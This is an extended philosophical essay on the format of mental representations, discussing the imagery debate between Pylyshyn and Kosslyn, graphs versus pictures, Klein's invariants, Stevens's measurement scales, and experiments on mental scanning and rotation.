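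Sloman knew that indexed assertions can do what an array does. He inferred that programmers can sometimes build analogical representations out of Fregean ones, which is nearly the opposite of Pylyshyn's conclusion that the analogical ones were never there. Sloman's view seems right about what makes a representation analogical. Pylyshyn's objection shows that being an array is not enough to make something a picture, and that a set of sentences may function as a picture if a program uses it in the right way.

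Whether functional space explains anything depends on why the theorist includes particular operations. If a theorist includes a rule about visiting intermediate cells only because people take longer over longer distances, the rule restates the finding. The rule would help explain the finding if there were independent reason to think that people's minds have to work that way.

### Stipulated operations and built-in ones

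Pylyshyn defined a mind's cognitive architecture as the properties that do not change directly when the person learns something or adopts a new goal. He illustrated this with a box that emits long and short pulses. Two short pulses usually come before a single short one, except after a certain sequence of long and short pulses. The pattern occurs because the box sends English words in Morse code, and in English spelling *i* usually comes before *e* except after *c*. An engineer could study the wiring without discovering this. If the box sent words in a language with other spelling rules, the same wiring would produce a different pattern.

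Mental scanning might resemble the pulses. People know that it takes longer to look across a larger part of a real map, and they may reproduce the delay when asked to imagine doing so. Pylyshyn proposed testing this by changing what people believe about the task. If their times change in a way that makes sense given the new beliefs, the delay is not due to the architecture. Kosslyn and colleagues agreed that the distinction matters and predicted that nobody could give the visual buffer a fourth dimension by deciding to. Both sides therefore accept that a spatial medium could explain something if it were part of the architecture, but they disagree about whether people have one.

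Such a medium would not have to be a surface. In *Imagery without arrays* (1979), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton remarked that Kosslyn's program would have been better if each cell had been a processor with access only to its neighbours, although he thought this would cause other problems. If our grid were twelve small processors in a box, with wires only between neighbouring cells, a signal from (1, 2) could reach (4, 2) only by going through other processors. We would not need to add a rule about scanning, because the signal could not jump unless we added a wire.

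An engineer could now move the processors around inside the box, leaving the same wires attached, until (1, 2) and (4, 2) were touching. As long as signals travel through the wires much faster than the processors work, the scan would take as long as before. The box contains no surface with the geometry of the image, but the constraint on scanning comes from how the box works, not from a theorist's stipulation. Pylyshyn's choice between a real space and a symbolic model of one leaves out this case. Gottschling (2003), in *Functional versus real space*, defended the same possibility in general terms. She accepted that a matrix is a poor example of functional space but denied that this rules out every other example. She suggested that the theory needs a set of nonspatial relations that obey the same constraints as spatial ones.

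The program with pointers is a less clear case. It has to go through the intermediate cells because it can move only by following pointers. But the underlying memory can retrieve any location directly, and a programmer could remove the constraint by giving the program a directory of all twelve nodes. Kosslyn and colleagues accepted this, arguing that even if the matrix is made of simpler subroutines, mental rotation should be explained at the level where the structure counts as spatial. That is reasonable for a computer, because anyone can read the program and see which operations it has. But nobody can read the brain's program, so a theorist needs other evidence about its operations.

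Kosslyn later looked for this evidence in anatomy. Some early visual areas of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, are laid out like the retina, so that neighbouring points on the retina affect neighbouring parts of the cortex. Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis, in *Mental imagery doesn't work like that* (2002), argued that the connections from these areas to later ones preserve the layout, and that the brain's wiring is therefore suited to reading it. They thought theories about the brain had the advantage that theorists cannot make up representations and processes as they see fit.

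This is better evidence than a layout alone because it concerns what the rest of the system can do with the layout, but it doesn't settle the matter. Gottschling noted that defenders of mental pictures must show that visual processes interpret an image in a way that depends on its shape in the cortex. Otherwise, the activity there could be a by-product. Sloman conceded that it isn't enough for an observer to be able to describe a structure as a picture, and Gottschling's requirement applies that point to brains.

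### Doing without arrays

Hinton thought imagery could work without arrays. He proposed that people use structural descriptions, which are networks with a node for each object or part and labelled links for the three-dimensional spatial relations between them. Each object has its own frame of reference, so the description of a horse can specify where the legs join the body whichever way the horse is facing. When someone imagines the horse from a particular viewpoint, the description also includes each part's position relative to the viewer.

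One of Kosslyn's examples was whether a horse's tail reaches below its knees. Many people say they have to picture the horse to answer. On Hinton's account, they choose a viewpoint, work out where the horse's body is relative to the viewer, use the stored links to work out where the knees and tail are, and then compare the two positions. A program would need the same positions to draw the horse in an array, so it would have what it needed to answer the question before it drew the image.

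He offered a similar explanation of why people "zoom in" to see small details. Suppose a system represents positions with an error of up to one unit. If two parts of an imagined object are at 50 and 52, the difference between them could seem to be anything from 0 to 4. If the person imagines the object ten times larger and works out the positions again from the stored relations, the parts are at 500 and 520, and the difference will seem to be between 18 and 22. Zooming in therefore helps even though the system has no cells that a detail could be too small to fit into.

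Hinton's main evidence against arrays was a figure made of two equal triangles, one pointing up and the other pointing down with its tip in the middle of the first one's base. People who imagine this figure usually find the diamond in the middle, but they have trouble finding two larger parallelograms that slant in opposite directions. The parallelograms are much easier to see on paper. If the mind stored only a pattern of filled cells, it should not matter whether the figure was described as two triangles or as two parallelograms, because the cells would be the same.

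The example is evidence against a bare array, but Kosslyn's model also builds images from organised units in long-term memory, and the images begin to fade as soon as they are in the matrix. Someone who has stored two triangles might lose part of the pattern before she could divide it up differently. Hinton's own theory is incomplete too, and he admitted that it was not clear why people should find it easier to change an image gradually than all at once. But he did show that a network can produce some of the effects that seemed to require an array, if its operations use the right quantities.

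### Glasgow's arrays and Harnad's reply

Glasgow and Papadias (1992), in *Computational Imagery*, defended arrays without claiming that people have them. They wanted programs that could reason efficiently about visual and spatial matters, such as the structure of molecules. Their system keeps descriptions in long-term storage and generates two kinds of array from them as needed. One shows which parts of space an object fills. The other, a symbolic array, has names in its cells and shows the relative positions of things, but not their sizes or exact distances apart.

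Glasgow and Papadias's main example is a map of Europe stored as an array, with country names in its cells. To find which countries are north of Germany, a program searches a small part of the array. If it had a list of facts such as "Holland is north of Belgium" instead, it would have to go through them all and repeatedly apply the rule that if X is north of Y and Y is north of Z, then X is north of Z. They concluded that the two formats can contain the same information without being computationally equivalent.

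Arrays are also easy to update, like the tree in which baboons may store their rankings. To move a country, the program deletes its name from one cell and inserts it in another. But like the seating plan, the array has no cell for an either-or fact, such as "Britain is north or south of Portugal."

These advantages are real, but they are measured against facts that have no useful index. Sloman's pointers would let a program go straight from Germany to the places immediately north of it, and then to the places north of those. The advantages therefore depend on the stored items together with the means of searching them. Glasgow and Papadias in effect accept this when they reuse arrays for other subjects. Given that John is taller than Mary and Sam is shorter than Mary, their program can store the names in the order John, Mary, Sam and find the tallest person by returning the first. The same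 row could list three towns from north to south, and a function called "northernmost" would also return the first item.

In *Exorcizing the Ghost of Mental Imagery*, Harnad (1993) replied to a later paper in which Glasgow presented arrays as a contribution to the debate about mental images. Harnad thought it was clear what it means for a photograph to depict something, but not what it means for an array to do so. He suggested that an array might be only a set of symbols that people can interpret as referring to a picture. He called arrays "merely another form of symbolic information", which differs from sentences in being numerical rather than logical, and said that the user supplies the interpretation of both.

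Harnad was also suspicious of the claim that arrays make spatial information explicit, and asked for whom it is explicit. In his view, all that matters computationally is whether the information and the means of extracting it are available. Most of what Glasgow wanted is compatible with this, because an array and a list of facts can differ greatly in how much work a program must do to extract an answer, even if both are symbolic and neither means anything to the program. Harnad's argument is stronger against the idea that an array in a computer is about Europe. The program would run the same way if the country names were meaningless strings of letters, so its success does not show what the array depicts.

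He suggested that tasks such as mental rotation may depend on analog representations instead. These would preserve the pattern at the senses in a recoverable physical form rather than turn it into numbers, and each part would match a part of the original pattern. Unlike Glasgow's arrays, such a representation would be connected to something outside it. But the system would still need processes that use the pattern's spatial relations. If it only checked the total amount of light, for instance, it would do just as well if the parts of the pattern were rearranged.

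## What stays the same under transformation in a picture and in a graph

An invariant is a property that stays the same under a given set of transformations. (Programmers use the word in a different sense in "representation invariant".) The total amount of light in a pattern is an invariant of rearrangement, but the distance between two bright spots is not, because rearranging the parts can move the spots. We can learn fairly exactly what a process uses by finding which changes make no difference to it.

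Mathematicians have classified geometries in this way since 1872, when Felix Klein joined the University of Erlangen. In *A comparative review of recent researches in geometry* (1872), Klein complained that geometry had split into almost separate theories, and he proposed to sort them by their transformations. He called a set of transformations a group if performing any two in succession has the same effect as a single transformation in the set. The rotations about a point form a group, because a turn of 30 degrees followed by a turn of 40 degrees is a turn of 70 degrees. Klein later added that a group must also contain the reverse of each transformation. A geometry is then the study of what the transformations in a group leave unchanged. The mathematician Richard Courant, quoted in *Klein vs Mehrtens* (2018), thought this did for geometry what the periodic system did for chemistry.

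Rotating a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 centimetres doesn't change the lengths of its sides. Doubling its size changes the lengths to 6, 8 and 10 but keeps the right angle and the ratios between the sides. If the triangle is drawn on a rubber sheet, stretching the sheet without tearing it can change the angles and ratios too, but the outline is still a single closed loop. As the group of allowed transformations gets larger, fewer properties stay the same.

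For a graph, the important transformation is renaming. If the teacher replaces the names in her graph of the seating plan with register numbers and leaves the links alone, the same pupils are still neighbours. The number of links at each point and the smallest number of steps from one point to another also stay the same. She can draw the points anywhere on the page, because their positions are not part of the graph.

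A transit diagram is close to a graph. Its designer can straighten the lines and space the stations evenly, and passengers can still count stops and see where to change trains. A street map is less flexible. Its publisher can print it at another scale, but if the publisher bends the streets, readers can no longer use it to judge walking distances. A passenger who measures the transit diagram with a ruler to decide whether to walk may therefore misjudge the distance. The diagram contains no mistake, but he has relied on a property that the designer was free to change.

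### Two ways to measure distance on a grid

Suppose 36 cells form a six-by-six grid. Each cell's name gives its column and then its row, counting from 0, so the corners are (0, 0), (5, 0), (0, 5) and (5, 5). A link joins each pair of cells that are adjacent horizontally or vertically, making 60 links in all.

A process that measures distance on a grid by counting steps along the links treats the grid as a graph, and one that uses straight-line distance treats it as a picture. The two can rank cells differently. Cell (0, 5) is 5 steps from (0, 0) and cell (3, 3) is 6, so (0, 5) is nearer by step count. But (3, 3) is nearer in a straight line, because its distance is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.24 units, while (0, 5) is still 5 units away.

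The two processes also respond differently when somebody changes the grid:

| Change to the grid | Steps to (0, 5) and (3, 3) | Straight-line distance to (0, 5) and (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 and 6 | 5 and 4.24 |
| Rotate it by a quarter turn | 5 and 6 | 5 and 4.24 |
| Double its size | 5 and 6 | 10 and 8.49 |
| Halve the gaps between rows | 5 and 6 | 2.5 and 3.35 |
| Tilt the columns so that they meet the rows at 60 degrees | 5 and 6 | 5 and 5.20 |
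| Cut the link between (0, 2) and (0, 3) | 7 and 6 | 5 and 4.24 |

Halving the gaps or tilting the columns changes which cell is nearer in the picture but not in the graph. Cutting the link changes which cell is nearer only in the graph.

These changes can reveal differences between programs that don't show up in ordinary use. A program could work out that (3, 3) is 6 steps from (0, 0) by adding its coordinates, without following any links. On the intact grid, its answers would always match those of a program that follows the links. After the cut, it would still give 5 steps for (0, 5), although the shortest route now takes 7.

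### Recovering the picture from the graph

It is tempting to think that the picture contains positions and the graph doesn't. But suppose someone gives the 36 cells random names and hands a program nothing except the list of 60 links. The program can still work out where every cell belongs:

1. Find the corners. They are the only cells with two links, since the other cells on the edge have three and the cells inside have four.
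2. Choose one corner, P, and another corner, Q, that is five steps from it.
3. For each cell, count the steps from P, d₁, and the steps from Q, d₂.
4. Let P be (0, 0) and Q be (5, 0). Then d₁ = x + y and d₂ = (5 − x) + y, so

x = (d₁ − d₂ + 5)/2 and y = (d₁ + d₂ − 5)/2.

For example, a cell that is 6 steps from P and 5 from Q is (3, 3). P and Q have to be neighbouring corners, because if Q were diagonally opposite P, d₁ and d₂ would add up to 10 for every cell, and the program could not distinguish (3, 3) from (1, 5).

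There are four choices for P and then two for Q, which gives eight sets of coordinates. They correspond to the eight symmetries of the grid: four rotations, including the one that leaves everything in place, and four reflections. The links fit all eight equally well, so the program can't determine whether it has reconstructed the original grid or its mirror image.

Klein's general principle for such cases was that studying a figure in relation to a fixed item is equivalent to studying it under only the transformations that leave that item in place. If the program marks P, the only remaining symmetries are doing nothing and reflecting the grid across the diagonal through P. If it also marks Q, only doing nothing remains. The coordinates therefore depend on the two marked corners as well as the graph.

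Straight-line distance requires further assumptions. The program can apply Pythagoras's theorem to the coordinates, but the result will be right only if all the steps are equally long and the rows meet the columns at right angles. The links contain no information about lengths or angles. This supports Pylyshyn's objection that distance is not in a matrix itself, but it doesn't make the program's answers arbitrary. If the cells are squares on a games board, the assumptions are true and the distances are correct. The stored links are the same whether a program counts steps or measures straight lines, but the two operations differ in the assumptions they require and in which changes leave their results the same.

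### Maps and graphs in navigation

Psychologists have asked whether people who learn their way around a place know it as a picture or as a graph. Ericson and Warren, in *Probing the Invariant Structure of Spatial Knowledge*, compared several possibilities. One was a Euclidean map, which puts every place in a single consistent set of coordinates. Another was a labelled graph, which consists of places joined by paths, with a rough length for each path and a rough angle at each junction.

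The labels in such a graph do not have to be geometrically consistent. Suppose three straight corridors join three places, and someone remembers their lengths as 2, 3 and 10 metres. No flat triangle has sides of those lengths, so a Euclidean map cannot represent all three, but a labelled graph can.

Ericson and Warren describe an earlier experiment in which people explored a virtual hedge maze with two hidden "wormholes". The wormholes moved people 6 or 10 metres and turned their view by 90 degrees. The maze was geometrically impossible, but people learned it as easily as an ordinary one and noticed nothing odd. When they later tried to take shortcuts, the wormholes strongly biased the directions they chose, which is hard to explain if they had been building a consistent map.

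Ericson and Warren tested whether people learn whatever geometry their surroundings have, so that they learn a graph from an impossible maze and a map from an ordinary town. They varied different properties in different mazes. In the Elastic Maze, some corridors alternated between a short and a long version, which changed an object's location but not the path that led to it. In the Swap Maze, pairs of objects changed places within one region, so the paths to them changed but the region did not. People's shortcuts did not reflect the shifts in location, even though the shifts were large enough to detect. Their choice of routes showed that they had learned a graph with approximate path lengths in every maze, so what they learned did not simply depend on which properties stayed constant.

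Shortcuts alone would have been poor evidence of a Euclidean map. According to *Non Euclidean navigation*, people can take detours and approximate shortcuts without one, by using other strategies well. A program that has only the 60 links can likewise take a perfect shortcut across the grid if it assumes equal spacing and right angles. The results may also depend on the setting. Peer, Brunec and colleagues, in *Structuring Knowledge with Cognitive Maps and Cognitive Graphs*, suggest that one person may have both kinds of knowledge and use whichever suits the environment and the task. A hedge maze might favour a graph, because people can see little beyond the next corner.

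### Which statements about numbers survive

Invariance can also determine which statements about measurements are meaningful. In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether human sensation could be measured, and its 19 members never agreed. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) thought they were arguing about the meaning of the word "measurement". He proposed classifying scales by how much their numbers could be changed and still serve their purpose.

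| Scale | Permitted changes | Example | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Replace each number with any other, one for one | Numbers on football players | Which items have the same number |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | Which item is harder |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant and add a constant | Temperature in Celsius | Which differences are equal |
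| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | Length | How many times longer one item is |

Each scale permits fewer changes than the one above it, so more statements about its numbers are meaningful. The claim that a day at 20°C is twice as warm as a day at 10°C fails in Fahrenheit, where the temperatures are 68 and 50. But the rise from 10°C to 20°C equals the rise from 20°C to 30°C on either scale, since the Fahrenheit temperatures are 50, 68 and 86.

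This explains why the average of 3, 1 and 4 made sense for the meteorologist's rainfall but not for the teacher's register numbers. If the meteorologist converts her millimetres to centimetres, the average changes from about 2.7 to about 0.27, which is the same amount of rain. If the teacher numbers her pupils in reverse alphabetical order instead, the numbers work just as well as labels, but her top row becomes 4, 6 and 3, with an average of about 4.3. The average has changed although nothing about the pupils has, so it isn't a fact about them. As with the grid, the contents of the computer's memory don't determine which changes are harmless.

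Stevens's rules did not allow averaging ordinal scores, but he acknowledged that psychologists often got useful results by doing so. Their averages were wrong to the extent that the intervals between scores were unequal. Straight-line distances on the grid are wrong in the same way if the cells are unevenly spaced. Narens (1981) observed that assuming a particular type of scale implicitly involves empirical assumptions about the thing being measured. Equal spacing is one such assumption, and a program can't check it by inspecting the links.

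### Formats as limits on change

For Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani, a format is a "computational profile" made up of inner and outer constraints. Inner constraints limit the values that a vehicle's parts can take. Outer constraints are the ways the values of some vehicles restrict the values of others. In their analogy, vehicles are like the limbs of an action figure. An arm that moves smoothly has different inner constraints from one that clicks between a few fixed positions. On some cheap toys, moving one leg also moves the other, which is an outer constraint.

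If each cell in the grid is either black or white, the inner constraint is that it has only two possible values. An ordinary array has no outer constraints, because a program can recolour any cell without affecting the rest. Place cells do have outer constraints, because these cells tend to activate one another. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani describe the whole system as a partially connected array governed by probabilities, without mentioning places. They point out that cells for neighbouring places are not next to each other in the hippocampus. On their account, someone could rearrange the cells without changing the format, as long as the connections and their effects stayed the same.

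Klein asked which properties survive a transformation, while they ask the slightly different question of which transformations a vehicle can undergo. Under their definition, the grid's stored links have the same format whether a program counts steps or measures straight lines. A program that works out coordinates also has a second format, made up of pairs of numbers from 0 to 5 that can vary independently. But the assumption that the rows and columns meet at right angles does not constrain those numbers, so a description of the format would leave it out. To know whether the program treats the grid as a picture, we also need to know what it does with the coordinates.

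One objection to this account is that it may allow endlessly many formats. A grid whose cells can take 256 shades of grey has different inner constraints from one with 255. If every such difference counts, almost no two systems will share a format, and a psychologist might as well describe each vehicle individually. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani reply that formats are clusters of similar profiles with fuzzy boundaries, which researchers can draw more or less finely depending on what they want to explain. Their example is the memory of a tenth birthday party. The brain seems to store the gist (there were other children, and it was in the afternoon) separately from details such as the colour of the cake. To explain how the brain gets from a detailed record to a gist, a theorist needs to distinguish a format with many possible values from one with few, but doesn't need to treat one extra shade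 as a new format.

Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani's *Frames of Discovery and the Formats of Cognitive Representation* accepts that scientists should give up on formats if the properties of vehicles vary unsystematically with context, or if every way of grouping them is ad hoc. This sensible concession makes the account depend on what researchers find. Researchers can choose how finely to divide formats, but I think a comparison with geometry helps show why this doesn't make formats subjective. Klein also called the choice of a group "quite arbitrary", but once a mathematician has chosen the rotations, she doesn't get to decide whether they preserve distance. Similarly, a psychologist can decide to ignore small differences in the number of shades, but whether any large ones remain depends on the systems.

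Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani also object to the words "picture" and "graph" themselves. People design pictures, maps and sentences to communicate with one another, and a brain may use formats that resemble none of these. In 1988, Pylyshyn and the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that networks of simple processors could not explain thought because the networks lack parts that combine like words. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and they believed that this ability required a sentence-like structure. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani respond that such networks can at least approximate the ability without sentence-like parts. The labelled graph also fits the familiar categories badly, since it contains distances that may be impossible to draw to scale on a flat sheet of paper.

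### Signals that come in families

Some representations have no parts that stand for anything. A honeybee tells other bees how far away nectar is by waggling, and more waggles mean a greater distance. In *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, Shea calls a family of signals like this "organized". A single systematic rule gives the content of every signal in the family, so similar signals have similar contents.

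Shea contrasts the bees' dance with the lanterns Paul Revere used to signal how the British army was arriving, one for by land and two for by sea. If everyone had agreed to swap the two signals, the system would have worked just as well, much as two football players can swap numbers. Shea calls such a system nominal, which is also Stevens's word for the players' numbers. Swapping the dances with two and five waggles would be more disruptive, because the bees would have to learn two exceptions to a simple rule. The rule also covers new cases, so the first bee ever to find nectar at 400 metres could still signal the distance correctly.

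The dance still differs from a map, where relations between dots represent relations between towns. Bees never compare two dances, so the relation between one dance and another doesn't represent anything. Shea reserves the term "structural representation" for cases like the map, and he thinks place cells are probably another. When an animal plans a route, these cells fire in chains, and picking the shortest chain is a way of picking the shortest route. The fact that one cell activates the next represents that two places are close together. This resembles counting steps on the grid.

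Shea's main claim is that organised signals are useful for computation. Suppose two neurons each fire five times a second for every object they represent, and a third neuron fires at the sum of their rates. If the first two represent 2 and 3 objects, they fire 10 and 15 times a second, so the third fires 25 times a second, which represents 5 objects under the same rule.

Stevens's scales describe what this depends on. If all three neurons doubled their rates for every number, the sum would still be right. But if each fired an extra ten times a second whatever the number, the first two would fire 20 and 25 times a second and the third 45 times, which would now stand for 7. Addition therefore requires a ratio scale. A neuron that just had to detect which group was larger would need only an ordinal scale, and would work equally well with the extra ten. The same firing rates can thus support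 different scales, depending on the operation.

Shea considers the objection that almost any process can perform almost any computation if a theorist is free to choose the contents, a problem familiar from Putnam's rock. He replies that two conditions constrain the choice. The similarities between signals must affect how the process unfolds, and the signals must relate to the world in a way the system can exploit, such as a correlation between firing rate and the number of objects. These conditions rule out many contents but still leave several. If the firing rates also correlate with the surface area of the objects, the three neurons are equally suited to adding areas. Shea uses the system's task to narrow the possibilities further.

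### A height map and a heat map

Suppose each of the 36 cells now holds a number. A surveyor has a grid of heights on a hillside, in metres above sea level, and an engineer has an identical grid of temperatures on a metal plate, in degrees Celsius. Either of them can rotate the grid. The surveyor can switch to feet and measure from the valley floor, just as the engineer can switch to Fahrenheit. The permitted changes are the same for both grids, and so are the invariants. A program that repeatedly moves to the neighbouring cell with the lowest number will roughly trace where water runs down the hill on the surveyor's grid, and where heat flows through the plate on the engineer's.

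Klein regarded coincidences of this kind as an advantage. He projected the points of a straight line onto a curve such as an ellipse, which turned every proposition about points on the line into one about points on the curve. He called the two theories "one and the same". This saves mathematicians from proving everything twice. It also means that invariants can identify a structure but not what it represents.

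A longer list of invariants wouldn't help, because both grids would satisfy it. Coelho Mollo, in *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation*, considers this a central difficulty for theories that derive content from shared structure. Such theories would give a representation many contents, only some of them relevant to what the system is doing. If someone swapped the surveyor's file with another engineer's, the program would still find a way down, and the surveyor might not discover the mistake until she had dug a drain in the wrong place.

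## Experiments on the format of mental images

Psychologists can't inspect the format of a mental image the way a programmer can look at code to see whether a file contains an array or a list. They have to rely on behavior, such as how long people take to answer a question about something they are picturing, and behavior depends on the operations performed on the image as well as its format. In the 1970s, Kosslyn thought response times could reveal the format anyway. If an image is like a display on a screen, its size, its edges and the distances within it should all affect how people use it.

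### Scanning, size and rotation

*Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information* (Kosslyn, Ball and Reiser, 1978) reported that people take longer to scan longer distances across a mental image. In one experiment, participants learned to draw a map of a fictional island with seven objects on it, including a hut, a tree and a rock. The experimenters placed the objects so that the 21 distances between pairs all differed by at least half a centimetre. Participants pictured the map, focused on one object, and then heard a word. Half the time, the word named another object on the map, and participants scanned to it and pressed a button when they arrived. Their times rose linearly with distance.

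A control group pictured the same map and focused on an object, but only had to decide whether a word named something on the map. They didn't have to consult the image, and distance had no effect on their response times. Kosslyn and colleagues took this as evidence against the view that people search a network of facts in which distant objects are more links apart, because the control group should then have been slower for distant objects too.

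In an earlier version of the experiment, longer distances also had more items along the way. The researchers therefore varied distance and number of items separately, by having people mentally scan three different distances past zero, one or two letters. Scanning took longer when the distance was greater and when there were more letters.

Another possibility was that people store neighbouring objects as a group and retrieve members of the same group faster. One test used drawings of faces with eyes 3, 4 or 5 inches above the mouth. With the drawing out of sight, participants focused on the mouth in their mental image and pictured the face as large as they could without losing its edges, half that size, or so large that only the mouth was visible. They then "glanced up" to check whether the eyes were light or dark. Kosslyn reported that times rose linearly with the distance between mouth and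 eyes, and that people took longer to scan larger images. Participants learned which size to picture only after the drawing was removed, so the way they grouped its parts while looking at it can't explain the effect of size.

Kosslyn also tried to measure the size of the display. He asked people to picture an object far away, imagine walking towards it, stop when it seemed to overflow their image, and estimate how far away it was at that point. An object of length L at distance d takes up a visual angle of 2 arctan(L/2d), so their estimates gave the angle of the largest possible image. His best estimate was about 20 degrees. At that angle, a horse 2 metres long overflows at about 5.7 metres, and a dog half a metre long at about 1.4 metres. The angle was roughly constant for pictures of different sizes, but it was smaller when the instructions defined "overflow" more strictly. Kosslyn concluded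 that images fade towards the edges. About a fifth of the people he tested could not do the task.

People also take longer to find details in a small mental image. One possible explanation is that they recall fewer facts about a cat when they picture it small, in which case the facts most closely associated with cats should come first. Claws are more closely associated with cats than heads are, and people who aren't using imagery confirm that a cat has claws faster than they confirm that it has a head. But when they look for these parts in a mental image, they find the head, which is larger, faster. This is good evidence against the idea that people search a list of facts in order of association, though not against the idea that they use a list that includes the size of each part.

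Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler had found a similar pattern for rotation in 1971. They showed eight adults pairs of line drawings of angular objects, each made of ten cubes, and asked whether the two drawings showed the same object or mirror images. When the objects were the same, people took about one second if the drawings had the same orientation, and their times rose linearly with the angle between them, by about one second for every 60 degrees. They were just as fast when the object was rotated in depth as when the drawing was rotated on the page. This is hard to explain if a mental image is a flat display, because turning an object in depth reveals surfaces that the drawing doesn't contain.

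### Anderson's argument from mimicry

Anderson (1978) argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that behaviour alone could never determine the format of an image. An experiment tests a format together with the operations a theorist assigns to it, so a theorist who changes the format can also change the operations so that the predictions stay the same.

His proof divides a theory into three functions. E turns a stimulus S into an internal state, T turns that state into another, and D turns the result into a response. A theory about pictures therefore predicts the response D(T(E(S))). A rival who prefers sentences needs a function f that translates each picture into a different set of sentences, and an inverse, f⁻¹, that translates them back. She can then use

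E\*(S) = f(E(S)), T\*(x) = f(T(f⁻¹(x))) and D\*(x) = D(f⁻¹(x)).

When she applies these in order, each f⁻¹ undoes the f before it, which leaves D(T(E(S))), the response that the picture theory predicted.

This looks like cheating, because T\* turns the sentences back into a picture, transforms the picture and then writes new sentences. Anderson replied that the formula shows only that a suitable operation exists, and that there is usually a simpler one. His example was a task in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or mirror-reversed. On the picture theory, they turn a grid of filled and empty squares a little at a time until the letter is upright, then compare it with a stored letter. On the rival theory, they store an R as six strokes, with facts about their lengths and angles, and turn it by changing the angles a little at a time. The two theories predict the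 same response times, and the second never uses a picture.

Kosslyn and James Pomerantz had objected that mental rotation should not be gradual in a theory based on sentences. Turning something upside down should be especially easy, because it only requires swapping "left" with "right" and "top" with "bottom". Yet people take longer to turn an image by 180 degrees than by 45. Anderson answered that a theory based on pictures doesn't explain gradual rotation either, since a computer can turn a grid by 180 degrees in the same number of operations as by one degree.

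The proof requires f to preserve every distinction that the original theory makes. A transit diagram can't mimic the island map, for example, because it would give two places the same description whether they were 3 centimetres apart or 5. Scanning times are therefore evidence that people remember distances, even if the times don't show in what format. The proof also assumes that the rival theorist's operations can be fast enough. If she has to translate back and forth, she must suppose that each of her steps takes less time than the single step they replace. Anderson allowed this because nobody knew enough about the brain to rule it out.

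Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, denied that the theorem supported Anderson's conclusion. He objected, among other things, to the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of the rival theories. He also argued that differences between representations can affect performance qualitatively. This is a fair objection to the idea that any two theories someone might actually propose are equivalent, but it is less effective against Anderson's central point that a theorist can often construct an equivalent theory after seeing an unwelcome result.

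### A list with a built-in delay

Suppose the tree on the map is 3 centimetres from the hut and 4 centimetres from the rock, and the hut is 5 centimetres from the rock. One program stores the map as an array and moves a point of focus across it at 10 centimetres per second. It takes another half-second to recognise the word and press the button.

A second program stores only three entries: "hut, tree, 3", "tree, rock, 4" and "hut, rock, 5". It finds the right entry, waits a tenth of a second for every centimetre, and presses the button. Its times are identical to the first program's. If it skips the delay, it also reproduces the control group's results, and if it halves the delay, it reproduces the effect of shrinking an image.

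| Journey | Distance | Moving focus | List with a delay | List with the delay reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hut to tree | 3 cm | 0.8 s | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| Tree to rock | 4 cm | 0.9 s | 0.9 s | 0.7 s |
| Hut to rock | 5 cm | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 0.6 s |

The last column shows why few psychologists would be happy with the list. For this column, the programmer has changed the rule so that the program waits a tenth of a second for each centimetre less than 6. The list is just as compatible with these times, but a focus that moves at a constant speed can't cover 5 centimetres in less time than 3. If the psychologist had predicted the times before the experiment, the moving focus would deserve more credit.

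In *Rules and Representations*, Pylyshyn (1988) gave a principled reason to reject the list with a delay. He dismissed Anderson's claim of indeterminacy, comparing it to a "crank's" claim that nobody can tell whether the earth is round. Psychologists want to know how people produce their answers, so two theories with the same inputs and outputs aren't necessarily equally good. Psychologists will prefer a theory that gets the response time from the number of operations it performs over one that merely calculates how long the response should take.

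This standard rules out the delay but not the list. A third program could store each object's position as a pair of numbers, then start from one object's pair and change it in one-millimetre steps until it matched the target's. It would take 30, 40 and 50 steps for the three journeys, so its times would reflect its operations, yet it has no array. The programmer would still have to explain why it takes small steps instead of jumping to the target, but the same is true of the moving focus, as Pylyshyn argued about matrices.

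Anderson thought that considering efficiency might help a little. Kosslyn and Pomerantz had claimed that a map is better than a table of distances for checking whether three cities lie on a straight line. Anderson pointed out that someone with the table only has to check whether two of the distances add up to the third. (For the hut, the tree and the rock they don't, because 3 + 4 is not 5.) Which format is faster therefore depends on the available operations. But a well-designed system often has special formats for different kinds of information. The programming language INTERLISP, for instance, had lists, arrays and strings, although programmers could have represented everything as lists if they had accepted much slower programs.

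Experiments might show that people process shapes and words so differently that a single format for both would be wasteful. Lynn Cooper and Peter Podgorny found that people took no longer to recognise polygons with 24 points than polygons with 6, which suggests that they compared whole shapes at once. Anderson wasn't convinced, because the incorrect alternatives for the complicated polygons had more points out of place, so participants could notice a difference while remembering a smaller proportion of the shape. Even a better experiment would show only that there are two formats, not that one of them is pictorial.

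### Tacit knowledge

Pylyshyn explained the scanning results by proposing that people simulate looking at a real map. He called the knowledge they draw on "tacit" because they can use it without being able to state it. If you picture a yellow filter over a blue one, you may "see" green where they overlap. But you could make the overlap any colour you liked, so the green can't come from a fixed mechanism for mixing colours in images. Pylyshyn noted that people who don't know how filters combine generally get the answer wrong. Similarly, if we asked you to imagine a full performance of the *Minute Waltz* and you finished in ten seconds, we would conclude that you had not done what we asked, and we would learn nothing about the format of your imagination.

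Pylyshyn called a result "cognitively penetrable" if it changes to match people's beliefs about the task, and reasoned that such a result can't come directly from the mind's fixed architecture. He and Liam Bannon tested whether scanning times are penetrable. They showed people a map with a light at each location. Whenever one light came on, another went off. Participants then imagined the map and pressed a button when they could "see" the next light. The distance between the lights did not affect their times. In another experiment, participants focused on one place on an imagined map and then gave the compass direction to it from a second place. This required them to consider the map from the second place, but distance again made no difference. Pylyshyn argued in 1981 that changing the instructions and the task could also alter the results for mental rotation.

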